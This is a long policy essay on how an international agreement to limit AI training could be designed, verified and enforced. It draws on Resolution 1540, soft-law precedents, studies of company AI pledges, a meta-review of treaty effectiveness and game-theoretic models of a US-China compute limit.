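Twenty-one years after Resolution 1540 was adopted, 185 states had submitted at least one report, eight never had, and only 39 had written a voluntary action plan, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council* (2025). The committee keeps a matrix of each state's laws, but its *1540 Matrices* page describes these as "not a tool for measuring compliance". High reporting rates therefore do not show that the laws work. In *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026), a legal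 study of the trade in made-to-order DNA, Berman argues that Resolution 1540 already obliges states to prevent misuse of this technology. Yet most states do not explicitly require sellers to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The next full review is due in 2027, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, reports that preparations have begun.

The Council could in principle do the same for AI by requiring every state to license large training runs. That would avoid years of ratification and bind states that had not signed an AI treaty. But all five permanent members would have to consent or at least abstain, and the United States currently rejects central international control.

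Resolution 1540 defines a non-state actor as a person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. If an AI resolution copied that definition, it would exclude a laboratory working for its government, and perhaps a private company with a government licence. Duties based on this definition would suit governments that want to stop rogue developers, but would be poorly suited to a race between the governments themselves.

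### What states pay for legal form

Governments often avoid legally binding agreements, even if legal force would help secure compliance. The legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal gave the standard explanation in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They describe agreements by how binding and precise they are and how much authority they delegate to a third party such as a court. Hard law scores high on all three. An agreement becomes softer as any of them weakens, so a vaguely worded treaty with no court is already partly soft.

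A binding treaty makes a state's promise of restraint more credible, because breaking it exposes the state to legal claims and a reputation for lawlessness, and gives ministries, lawyers and campaigners at home an argument for compliance. But a treaty takes time to conclude, since lawyers must check every phrase and legislatures must approve the result. It also reduces the state's sovereignty, especially if an outside body can interpret its duties, and its flexibility, which is a serious loss when nobody knows how a technology will develop.

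This reasoning supports both hard and soft law for a limit on AI training. Abbott and Snidal expect states to want hard law when cooperation is valuable but cheating is tempting and hard to see, and such a limit fits that description well. They also expect the loss of sovereignty to be greatest in matters of national security, and uncertainty to favour soft arrangements. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, for example, might be obsolete by the time enough parliaments had ratified the treaty.

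Negotiators can reduce the drawbacks of a binding treaty by making only part of the arrangement binding. For synthetic DNA, Berman recommends a binding duty to screen orders, with separate technical standards for screening that are easier to revise. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly lets its parties change technical annexes by a simplified procedure. They used it to add the Novichok nerve agents to the most tightly controlled list. Governments proposed the change in late 2018 and it took effect in June 2020, which is quick for a treaty but slow compared with AI development.

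Another option is a narrower treaty. *A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* (2026) argues for separate agreements on specific problems, beginning with armed conflict, because countries may agree more easily on a narrower subject. That is plausible, but a narrower treaty would not be easier to verify. Under a treaty on military AI alone, states would have to open the programmes they most want to hide.

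### Non-binding arrangements that had an effect

A commitment can be credible without being legally binding. In 1987 seven governments set up the Missile Technology Control Regime, a set of shared export guidelines that is not based on a treaty. Members agreed to be extremely reluctant to sell complete rockets that could carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The regime now has 35 members. Argentina abandoned its Condor II ballistic missile and joined in 1993, and South Africa joined in 1995 after giving up its own long-range rockets.

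It is hard to say how much of this the guidelines achieved by themselves. They are not binding, but members apply them through their own export laws, which do bind companies. Since 1990 American law has also required sanctions on foreign firms that trade in the controlled items in certain circumstances, and most of the enforcement has been American. North Korea and Iran, which stayed outside the arrangement, went on to build long-range missiles. Members could also depart from the guidelines easily because no treaty prevented it. In July 2020 the United States announced that it would treat some large, slow drones less strictly, after failing to persuade the other members to change the rule.

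Supplier governments could agree on a list of chips and chip-making machines that suppliers would refuse to sell to states that have not accepted a limit on AI training. Because few firms make these products, this arrangement could work without a treaty for as long as the supplier governments agreed with one another.

In 1975, 35 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Helsinki Final Act, a declaration on borders, security, trade and human rights. They deliberately chose not to make it a treaty. The Soviet government wanted recognition of Europe's post-war borders and probably did not expect the human rights passages to matter. In 1976 dissidents in Moscow formed a group to record violations of those passages, and similar groups appeared elsewhere in the Soviet bloc. Western diplomats could regularly raise the cases at follow-up conferences. The political scientist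 Daniel Thomas argued in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that this pressure helped bring down communist rule, while other historians put more weight on economic failure and Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. The declaration did little to protect the dissidents themselves, and the Moscow group's founder, Yuri Orlov, was sentenced to seven years in a labour camp.

In the Stockholm Document of 1986, which was only politically binding, the Helsinki states accepted on-site inspections of military exercises with no right of refusal. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following year. Governments that want verification can therefore agree to it without a treaty. But these inspections offered reassurance about exercises and did not limit weapons, so a state gave up little by allowing them.

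The UN's norms for cyberspace are a less encouraging precedent. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on eleven voluntary norms of responsible behaviour, including that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure or computer emergency response teams, or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts. On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the experts' report. That day hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and in 2020 American prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over that attack and others.

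The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an opinion column on the lessons for AI, recounts how the norms survived. The experts deadlocked in 2017, but two rival UN groups both reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and a permanent UN body has since taken over, still without binding rules. The columnist concludes that norms without enforcement can build habits of consultation and a common language. The norms also help governments explain why an attack was wrong, which may make joint sanctions easier. There is much less evidence that they have stopped a determined state from attacking.

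### How well companies have kept their AI pledges

Researchers have measured compliance with voluntary AI pledges only among companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined the eight promises that 16 companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They split the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company pays outsiders who report flaws in its AI systems. Two researchers scored each company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion.

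The 16 companies averaged 53 per cent, from 13 for Apple to 83 for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten averaged 41. Companies did well where the promise suited their business, and all 16 reported their models' capabilities. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Companies averaged either 17 or 23 per cent on securing model weights, the files that would let a thief run the model. The paper gives both figures because it scores Palantir zero in one passage and gives it full marks in the table.

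A low score could mean that a company broke its promise or that it kept the promise without disclosing it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that firms have good reason not to describe their security in detail. Some high scores also mean little, because companies that made no images or audio still received passing scores for labelling AI-generated images and audio. More fundamentally, the study has no comparison with what these companies would have done without the pledge. The pledges were also politically fragile. Shortly after the 2024 election, FedScoop asked the 16 signatories whether they would keep them, and only a handful said publicly that they would, according to *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

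The Frontier Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit, which 20 companies eventually signed, also required them to publish frameworks stating when they would consider a model too dangerous. Eight had not done so by late 2025, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent. A company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent.

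These scores measure how demanding the documents are, so a company could score low and still follow its framework perfectly. Judging a young industry by the standards of nuclear power also guarantees low marks. The companies' wording is more revealing than the scores. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so an outsider could not tell whether they had kept the commitment.

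Companies can also rewrite their promises. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive framework versions and found that 75 per cent of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. Readers could not identify 64 per cent of the significant changes from the company's own account of the revision, or 30 per cent if a vague mention counted. An AI system did the first round of coding and no second person coded the material independently, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. A party to a treaty would need the other parties' agreement to soften its obligations, or would have to withdraw openly. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) adds that when one laboratory weakens its standards, competition gives the others a reason to follow.

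Domestic law has begun to make some of these promises enforceable. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but it now has dates attached. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether the companies meet those dates.

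This evidence about companies does not carry over directly to states. If a company breaks its word, its government can legislate, as California did, and its customers, employees and investors may object. States have no higher authority above them, and a government hiding a military training run would publish nothing for researchers to score. But governments watch each other with intelligence services and deal with each other on many subjects at once, so they may punish a broken promise in ways that rival companies cannot. The company studies also lack a comparison group that made no pledge, and statistics on treaties have a similar problem because states choose which ones to join.

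The studies are more relevant to how a state would carry out an AI treaty, because the state would have to control its companies to keep its own promise. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are specific, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable. A government that instead cited its companies' existing frameworks as proof of compliance would be relying on documents that the companies can quietly change.

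## Do treaties with enforcement clauses achieve more than treaties without them?

Enforcement clauses probably help when a treaty asks a lot of its parties, but the statistical evidence is thin. The largest review of treaty research found that, outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms were the only accountability provisions associated with better results. Only two of the treaties behind that finding had such mechanisms, and both concerned the environment. An older debate about why states break their promises is more useful to AI negotiators.

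### Combining 82 studies of 53 treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) was an attempt to combine every quantitative study of treaties' effects. Steven Hoffman, who led the work, wrote in a summary for Democracy Without Borders, a campaign group, that the team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records. They found 224 studies that measured a treaty's impact, of which 82 gave enough detail to pool. Those 82 contained 199 estimates of the effects of 53 treaties, fewer than four per treaty on average.

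The project began in public health, and *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016) set out its method in advance. The team planned to include any study of an outcome that bears on health, which they interpreted broadly to include armed conflict, carbon emissions, human rights and trade. At least two people would screen each paper independently. The searches described in the paper ended in July 2014, so newer research may be missing.

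Nobody can assign treaties to countries at random, so the studies compared countries or years that also differed in other ways. The reviewers found a serious risk of bias in only two of the 82 studies, but hidden differences between states that join a treaty and states that stay out could still have affected the results.

Child labour and tariffs are measured in different units, so the team needed a common scale. The 2016 plan was to divide the difference in average outcome with and without a treaty by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the outcome normally varies. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 on that scale is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers by Poirier and Hoffman, reports that the finished review used Z-statistics instead. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, and values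 beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

A Z-statistic depends on the amount of data as well as the strength of the effect. If two studies find the same effect but one has a hundred times as many observations, its Z-statistic will be about ten times larger. Pooled Z-statistics show whether treaties tended to move outcomes in the intended direction and how strong the evidence is, but a negotiator cannot use them to estimate how many breaches a treaty would prevent.

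The table combines the results with the counts of treaties in Down To Earth's *More harm than good*.

| Policy area | Treaties | With an enforcement mechanism | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Positive |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | None measurable |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | None measurable in any of the four areas |

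The best performers included the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization, and the treaty that founded the South American trade bloc Mercosur. Studies linked GATT to lower child labour, and the worst performer, the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, to more of it. The finding about the convention is doubtful because every UN member except the United States has ratified it, which leaves researchers almost no non-members for comparison.

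Studies conflict on whether the Convention Against Torture reduces torture. One found that signatories were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another found that they were more likely to. The reviewers suspect that repressive governments sign such treaties for the political credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them. But governments that ratified four prominent human rights treaties received almost no extra aid, economic agreements or public praise afterwards, so the credit cannot be worth much.

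### How much rests on two environmental treaties

Hoffman and colleagues compared the effects of treaties with and without four kinds of accountability provisions, excluding trade and finance treaties. Transparency provisions require parties to share information, oversight provisions allow someone to monitor them, complaint provisions allow someone to rule on grievances, and enforcement provisions set sanctions, such as fines or expulsion from a treaty body. Only enforcement provisions were associated with better results.

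The comparison covered 33 treaties, two of which had enforcement mechanisms. Any other advantage those two had, such as a cheap technical fix or a membership of rich countries, would look like a benefit of enforcement. More studies of the same two treaties would not solve this, because separating the effect of enforcement from those other advantages requires more treaties with enforcement mechanisms.

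Trade and finance offer a more balanced comparison, with nine treaties in one group and eleven in the other, and enforcement clauses made no difference there. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Mathieu Poirier, one of the reviewers, said that these treaties worked with or without enforcement. One plausible reason is that a government can answer a broken tariff promise by raising its own tariffs, whether or not the treaty provides for it. If so, penalties still encouraged compliance, even when the treaty did not specify them. Retaliation of this kind would not suit a limit on AI training.

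The 2022 review's classification of treaties raises a further doubt. It counted none of the human rights treaties as having an enforcement mechanism, including the European Convention on Human Rights, which was among the treaties with poor results. It must therefore have treated the court in Strasbourg as something milder, presumably a complaint procedure, although the court's judgments are binding. Koremenos, by contrast, found punishment provisions in almost half of the human rights agreements in her random sample. The findings may differ partly because the 2022 review included only treaties whose effects had already been studied, and the definitions probably differ too.

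Hoffman and colleagues concluded cautiously that enforcement mechanisms have the "potential" to improve treaties outside trade. The policy brief goes further, advising that future treaties of this kind without enforcement "are unlikely to be worth their considerable effort". Two treaties are too few to support that advice, and the brief itself acknowledges that many of the treaties with no measurable effect may simply lack rigorous studies.

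The review also found that effects were largest when measured from signature, much smaller from ratification, and absent from entry into force. Hoffman and colleagues infer that negotiation changes governments more through contact, publicity and shared norms than through law. *Before ratification* offers another explanation, based on trade agreements between rich and poor countries. Between signing and ratification, poorer countries adopted car emission standards to win over groups whose support the richer country's government needed to ratify. If that pattern is common, leverage explains part of the early effect. A government negotiating an AI treaty could use the same leverage by withholding ratification until its rival had passed a law on licensing large training runs.

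### Why high compliance can mean little

If ten of the imagined treaty's twelve parties never had the chips or the wish to exceed its limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, those ten would stay under the limit even without a treaty. If the treaty then persuades one of the other two to comply, officials can report a compliance rate of 92 per cent, although the treaty has changed the behaviour of only one state. The state still exceeding the limit may be the one that matters most.

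States mostly join treaties that require what they already meant to do, which is known as the selection problem. The countries that accepted emission targets under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change were mainly wealthy democracies that were likely to cut emissions anyway. Once that and earlier trends are accounted for, membership had no detectable effect on their emissions.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, explain the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to rehearsals have hurt the orchestras in her district. She attends fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, and counts about the same small number of wrong notes in both. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but her orchestras had switched to easier pieces because they didn't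 want to embarrass themselves. Governments likewise avoid spending years negotiating a treaty they expect to break.

Selection affects which treaties have enforcement clauses as well as which governments join them. If negotiators add penalties mainly where they expect cheating, treaties with penalties will have worse records, and the clauses will look ineffective even if they help. If governments accept penalties only for rules they are confident of keeping, the clauses will look more effective than they are. Both probably happen, so a simple comparison of treaties with and without penalties could be biased in either direction.

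### Whether to punish a breach or help to fix it

In the early 1990s several scholars, whom critics called the managerial school, concluded from states' generally good record of complying with treaties that enforcement hardly mattered. The school's leading members, the American legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, argued that states seldom break treaties on purpose. They attributed most breaches to vague rules, to governments lacking the staff or money to carry out their promises, or to economic and social changes that no government controls.

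An AI treaty would produce many such breaches. Two honest regulators could disagree about whether a training limit covers the computation used to adjust a finished model, and a small country might have no one able to audit a data centre. The managerial remedies make sense in these cases: clearer procedures for settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness about what each party is doing.

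The Chayeses also had practical objections to sanctions. Sanctions work best against poor and weak countries, and only major powers can impose them alone, which makes them look illegitimate. They can also start a long exchange of retaliation that does more harm than the original breach. *International Treaty Enforcement as a Public Good* (2006) quotes their verdict that writing sanctions into treaties is "largely a waste of time", but disagrees. It argues that a state that punishes a violator bears the burden while all the others share the benefit, so each waits for another to act. It recommends that environmental treaties give an institution the job of punishing violators.

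Managerialists also pointed out that states rarely use the sanctions they have. This is equally consistent with the rival theory, because a penalty that deters everyone never has to be used.

Downs and colleagues agree that states generally comply with treaties but dispute the reason. They argue that most treaties require only a modest change in behaviour, so a state gains little from cheating even if nobody punishes it. They define a treaty's depth as how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Researchers cannot observe what states would have done, but they can estimate it from conditions at the time of signing or by extending the earlier trend.

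As a treaty demands more of its members, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating, so the treaty needs heavier penalties to hold together. In one illustration, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 per cent cut, but even a threat to end it permanently can sustain a cut of no more than about 37 per cent. If this argument is right, managerial methods have a good record because states have used them on easy problems.

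However, weakly enforced treaties do not always have modest aims. *The Political Economy of Weak Treaties* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) analyses why democracies have signed hundreds of environmental agreements that mostly lack effective enforcement or monitoring. It attributes this to elections, because leaders seeking re-election may negotiate treaties that are overambitious and too weak to make a successor comply. A depth score based on the written targets would rate such treaties as deep, even if nobody carries them out.

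### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would group treaties by depth, meaning how far they depart from what states would have done anyway, and compare compliance with and without enforcement at each level. Downs and colleagues would expect compliance to collapse in deep treaties without penalties. The managerial school would expect it to fall where rules are vague or governments are poor, regardless of depth. The 2022 review could not run this test because it did not measure depth.

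Which governments violate a treaty is also evidence of why violations happen. If most breaches come from a lack of capacity, they should occur mainly among understaffed governments, which have little reason to hide them and should improve once they receive help. Late reports under the Arms Trade Treaty fit this pattern. Breaches driven by temptation should instead occur mainly among capable states with much to gain, which will conceal them. Building an undeclared data centre would be a deliberate breach of this kind.

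Researchers could also look at cases where the same states kept roughly the same rules but strengthened enforcement. For example, a government that lost a trade case under GATT could block the ruling by itself, but from 1995 it could no longer do so under the World Trade Organization. The comparison is imperfect because the members changed many other rules at the same time.

Hug and Wegmann (2012) argue that studies of human rights treaties contradict one another partly because each tests a single mechanism in isolation, although mechanisms may depend on each other. Their comparison of regional human rights systems allowed for interaction between management and enforcement. Their reasoning applies well to AI, since neither inspections nor penalties would achieve much alone.

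The best recent evidence for the managerial side comes from reporting. *The Proof Is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) examines the reports that governments submit to human rights monitoring bodies, which cannot punish anyone. Research has associated this reporting with better rights practices, and the paper looks for the reasons, such as officials learning from the process and domestic campaigners using it to press for change. This seems to contradict the 2022 review, which found no benefit from transparency or oversight provisions. Both findings may be right, because a treaty can require reports without governments taking them seriously. Governments that are more willing to protect rights probably also report better, so selection could explain part of the association.

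Newer work does little to resolve whether enforcement clauses make treaties more effective. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, a 2024 model of environmental treaties, counts enforcement among the features that make an institution effective, so it assumes the benefit that needs testing. *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic*, a 2025 article on the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement, argues that softer mechanisms can secure compliance and recommends combining self-reporting with independent review. It acknowledges that countries' self-assessments of their readiness can be manipulated and that some states refused to cooperate in past emergencies.

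Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* summarises a 2025 comment in *Nature* by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, who judge most environmental treaties ineffective. They argue that governments designed many of them for another era and for more manageable problems. If they are right, adding penalties to an outdated treaty would only make states follow rules that no longer help.

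### When negotiators write penalties in

Koremenos's sample can help explain which treaties get such clauses, because her team coded the problem each agreement was meant to solve. In an enforcement problem, each state would gain by cheating while the others comply. In a distribution problem, states all want a deal but disagree about whose version to adopt. Koremenos argues that negotiators fit the clauses to the problem, so penalties should appear mainly where a state has a reason to cheat.

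Provisions for settling disputes are a related but milder feature. About half of the agreements in the sample have them, including under a third of the environmental agreements and about twice that share of the human rights ones. Some only encourage friendly negotiation, while others require the parties to accept a binding ruling, so a count of treaties "with dispute settlement" combines weak and strong provisions.

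Some treaties that seem to need penalties lack them. Koremenos contrasts the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no punishment provisions, with the International Coffee Agreements that began in the early 1960s, which specified them in detail. The coffee agreements gave each exporting country a quota and cut the later quotas of any country that exceeded it.

Koremenos (2013) argues in *What's left out and why?* that states sometimes leave punishment out of treaties by design because they expect to deliver it informally. To test this, she built a statistical model to predict which agreements would contain enforcement mechanisms, then checked whether the agreements it got wrong had the features that should favour informal punishment. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a natural candidate for informal punishment, since in 1968 the two superpowers could threaten or reward most of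 the countries they worried about.

If she is right, the 2022 review counted some treaties as having no enforcement even though strong states stood ready to punish violators. The gap between treaties with and without enforcement clauses would then understate what punishment achieves. Written clauses would also sometimes be unnecessary, but probably not in an AI treaty between the United States and China, because neither could pressure the other as both pressured smaller countries.

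### Applying the evidence to a limit on AI training

The statistical evidence is weakest for the treaties most relevant to AI negotiators. None of the security treaties in the 2022 review had an enforcement mechanism, so it contains no comparison between those with one and those without. The review also covered only treaties with more than two parties, which excluded the nuclear arms agreements between Washington and Moscow. Those are probably the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing.

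Depth is a more useful guide, and for AI it would change over time. If the largest training run at signature used 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a limit of 10²⁶ would halve it. If developers would otherwise have made their runs four times larger each year, they would have reached 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP after two years, thirty-two times the limit. A penalty that outweighed the gains from cheating on the first day might be far too small by then. Negotiators who fix penalties before signature would do better to tie them to the size of the breach, or to schedule increases, than to set a single amount.

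The same treaty would remain shallow for countries with few chips. Their most likely breaches are late reports, unclear laws and untrained inspectors, and money and expertise would help them more than threats. Severe penalties would matter mainly for the few states able to train frontier models. A treaty could offer help first when a government reports its own problem and move straight to penalties when inspectors find a hidden site. A capable state might then report a violation just before inspectors found it, so the offer would need to have a deadline and require the state to stop the training run.

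Having fewer parties may also help. The 2022 review found weaker effects for treaties negotiated in larger forums, perhaps because every additional government asks for a concession. But forum size may not be the cause, since trade agreements often come from smaller groups and perform better for other reasons.

In a study of more than 200 global environmental treaties, monitoring and enforcement provisions had no significant effect on how many countries ratified. More specific obligations discouraged ratification, and promises of assistance encouraged it. Penalties in environmental treaties are usually mild, though, and a government might react differently to a clause that could cut off its supply of chips.

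## When does a promise to punish make an agreement stable?

A promise to punish makes an agreement stable if it meets Iklé's condition, that a would-be violator fears consequences that outweigh its gains. Koopmanschap and Barten end their analysis at detection and leave open what response would be enough. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show what a sufficient response depends on, though it cannot predict what governments will do.

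### A game between two states

In a simple model of an agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training, each state chooses in each round, which might last a year, whether to respect the limit or secretly exceed it. If both respect it, each gets 3 points. If only one exceeds it, that state gets 5 because it pulls ahead, and the other gets 0. If both exceed it, each gets 1, since neither gains a lead and both live with the danger. If they played only once, each would do better by exceeding the limit whatever the other did, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

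Playing repeatedly gives a state something to lose. Suppose leaders value a point in the next round at 0.8 of a point now, a weight written as d. Suppose also that inspectors discover cheating with probability p in each round, and that after a discovery both states race for good. This unforgiving response is known as a grim trigger. A leader tempted to cheat can then do the following sum:

1. Cheating for one round gains 5 − 3 = 2 points.
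2. Detection costs 3 − 1 = 2 points in every later round. The first of these losses is worth 1.6 points today, the next 1.28, and so on, which adds up to 2 × 0.8 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 8.
3. The cheat pays that price only if inspectors find out, so the expected cost is 8p.
4. Restraint is the better choice if 8p is at least 2, so p must be at least 0.25.

If R stands for the reward for mutual restraint, T for the temptation to cheat and P for the payoff from open racing, the general condition is:

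d·p·(R − P) ≥ (T − R)(1 − d)

The left side is the loss per round after detection, reduced to account for the chance of escaping detection and the one-round delay before the loss starts. The right side is the one-off gain from cheating, spread evenly over all rounds. A gain of 2 points now is worth the same as 0.4 points in every round. The condition also applies to a state that plans to cheat until it is detected. When p is 0.25, cheating until detected and never cheating are each worth 15 points.

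Suppose the treaty includes a pledge to impose a sanction, such as a chip embargo, that lowers a detected cheater's payoff by a further 2 points per round. The table shows the chance of detection needed to keep the agreement stable with and without the sanction, for patient and impatient leaders.

| Response to a detected breach | Cheat's loss per round | Detection needed, d = 0.8 | Detection needed, d = 0.5 |
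|---|---|---|---|
| Open racing | 2 | 25% | 100% |
| Racing and a sanction the cheat is sure of | 4 | 12.5% | 50% |
| Racing and a sanction the cheat expects half the time | 3 | about 17% | about 67% |

The pledged sanction halves the chance of detection that inspectors must achieve, but doubt about whether the others will impose it cancels a third of that reduction. Patience matters as much as either factor. Leaders who expect to lose office soon, or who think the AI race will be over in a few years, may put little weight on later rounds. If d is 0.5, the threat of open racing deters them only if detection is certain.

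Punishment may also be unnecessary, if cheating itself frightens the cheat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both. Their model contains no penalties, and the outcome depends on how bad the leaders think a catastrophe would be, how far one state leads and how much the winner gains. It produces four situations:

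- In "safe harmony", both states are so afraid of catastrophe that each pauses out of self-interest.
- In "trust", each will pause if the other does, so they mainly need reassurance.
- In "subversion", the leading state pauses but the weaker one sees a chance to overtake it and races.
- In "preemption", both race, even if they expect the race to end badly.

Preemption is most likely, and penalties are most needed, when the states are almost equal. Where the risk is subversion, penalties need to deter only the weaker state. Negotiators would first have to know which situation they are in, and that depends on beliefs that each government has reasons to misrepresent.

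### When a single breach is decisive

In the game above, a state that cheats falls back to 1 point as soon as inspectors catch it. That assumption is reasonable for tariffs, which other states can match. It may be wrong for advanced AI, because a state that had already built a decisive system might keep its lead after being caught and be strong enough to ignore any sanction.

Suppose a state that cheats completes such a system unless inspectors catch it within three rounds, and then collects 5 points per round permanently. The chance of detection per round needed to deter cheating rises from 25 per cent to about 35 per cent. It is about 43 per cent if the state needs only two rounds and about 63 per cent if it needs one. These figures assume that the other state can resume the race without a disadvantage if it discovers the breach in time. If discovery always comes after completion, no later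 penalty can deter the breach, however large, because the cheating state never suffers it. The other parties then have to stop the work before it finishes, for example by shutting down the data centre.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long a leading country would have to respond if a rival broke an agreement to pause AI development. In its model, the follower is six months behind, and both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. If the follower secretly resumes, it needs 12 months to catch up, because it can copy less and less as the gap closes. The leader has to notice and restart its own programme within that time. But the stock of chips keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. The time needed to catch up falls to 8.6 months after a year of compliance and 5.7 months after two, although the visible gap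 between the countries has not changed.

Shorter windows need more intensive inspection, which both countries have to pay for. With the payoffs in Gan's example, a 32 per cent chance of catching a breach within the window is enough to deter one. But after 18.9 months, the necessary inspections cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Halving the cost of inspection extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents an agreement.

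Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts, but they show how delay shortens the agreement. It lasts until month 14.8 instead of 18.9 if the leader needs one month to organise its response, and until month 10.9 if it needs two. This is a strong argument for agreeing on the response before signature, because parties that begin to negotiate penalties after discovering a violation use up the time in which penalties could work. The chemical weapons procedure against Syria took longer than the whole window in Gan's model.

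The window is also shorter between closely matched rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader catches up in 4.4 months. An agreement between the two could not even begin at the example's inspection costs, but it could at half those costs.

Deterring a breach is also a lower standard than preventing one. At the 32 per cent threshold, a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that rate to 10 per cent would take about six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times what either country would pay for. An agreement that restrains a calculating government could therefore still offer little protection against a reckless one.

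Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a similar result for two AI firms and suggest it might apply to the United States and China. Each firm can keep its AI in step with safety research, which advances at a fixed speed, or race ahead and expose both firms to the risk of disaster. Each sees the other's progress only after a lag, when new models are deployed. A firm that secretly speeds up builds a lead during the lag and keeps it, because both firms have the same top speed. If safety research moves at half that speed and the lag is six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work.

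Whether the threat of a race can stop firms from getting ahead of safety depends on the risk of disaster. If the risk is low, no equilibrium stops them both, however short the lag in observing a rival's progress. At intermediate risk, they can both hold back only if the lag is below a critical length. At high risk, neither firm wants to race ahead, so the lag does not matter. Secrecy about models in internal use therefore does the most damage at intermediate risk.

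The design of the limit can make an agreement more stable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that stability depends largely on how much the first state to defect raises its chance of winning the race. A treaty that kept large stocks of chips idle but ready to use would do poorly by this measure, because a violator could restart at once.

### Whether the injured state would punish

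A threat deters only if the other side believes it. Under a grim trigger, the injured state punishes a breach by racing, which earns it 1 point per round, although it could earn 3 by forgiving the cheat and cooperating again. After the breach is discovered, the cheat can apologise and propose a fresh start, and both states gain if the victim agrees. The threat is unlikely to deter a state that foresees this.

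The economist Scott Barrett therefore requires a credible agreement to withstand such renegotiation. In *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998), a state that cheats must make amends by cooperating while the others do not, and the others must prefer this to forgiving it at once. In the two-state game, the cheat could hold back for four rounds while its rival advances. The rival gets 5 points per round, so it has no reason to stop early. The cheat gets 0 but accepts this because refusing would only delay its return to 3 points per round. Deterrence then requires a detection chance of about 28 per cent, barely more than when the punishment is permanent racing.

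Under an AI treaty, this form of amends would have the victim train the models that the treaty forbids. The violator could instead hand over chips or pay compensation, which would follow the same logic without adding to the danger.

Fear of AI can make a threat to punish more or less credible. *The Closing Window* (2026) acknowledges that leaders may hesitate to commit to enforcement, especially military force, but argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably follow through. In Gan's model, however, the injured country restarts AI development only if the position it recovers is worth more than the extra cost and risk of a race. In a version where a race carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, the leading country would rather let the violator go ahead than race against it, so no amount of monitoring can deter a breach. The threat becomes credible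 only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

Frightened leaders may be eager to stop a violator but unwilling to do so by racing. They would more plausibly carry out penalties that do not increase the danger, such as cutting off chip supplies. They could also threaten to sabotage a rival's data centres, though this has its own risks.

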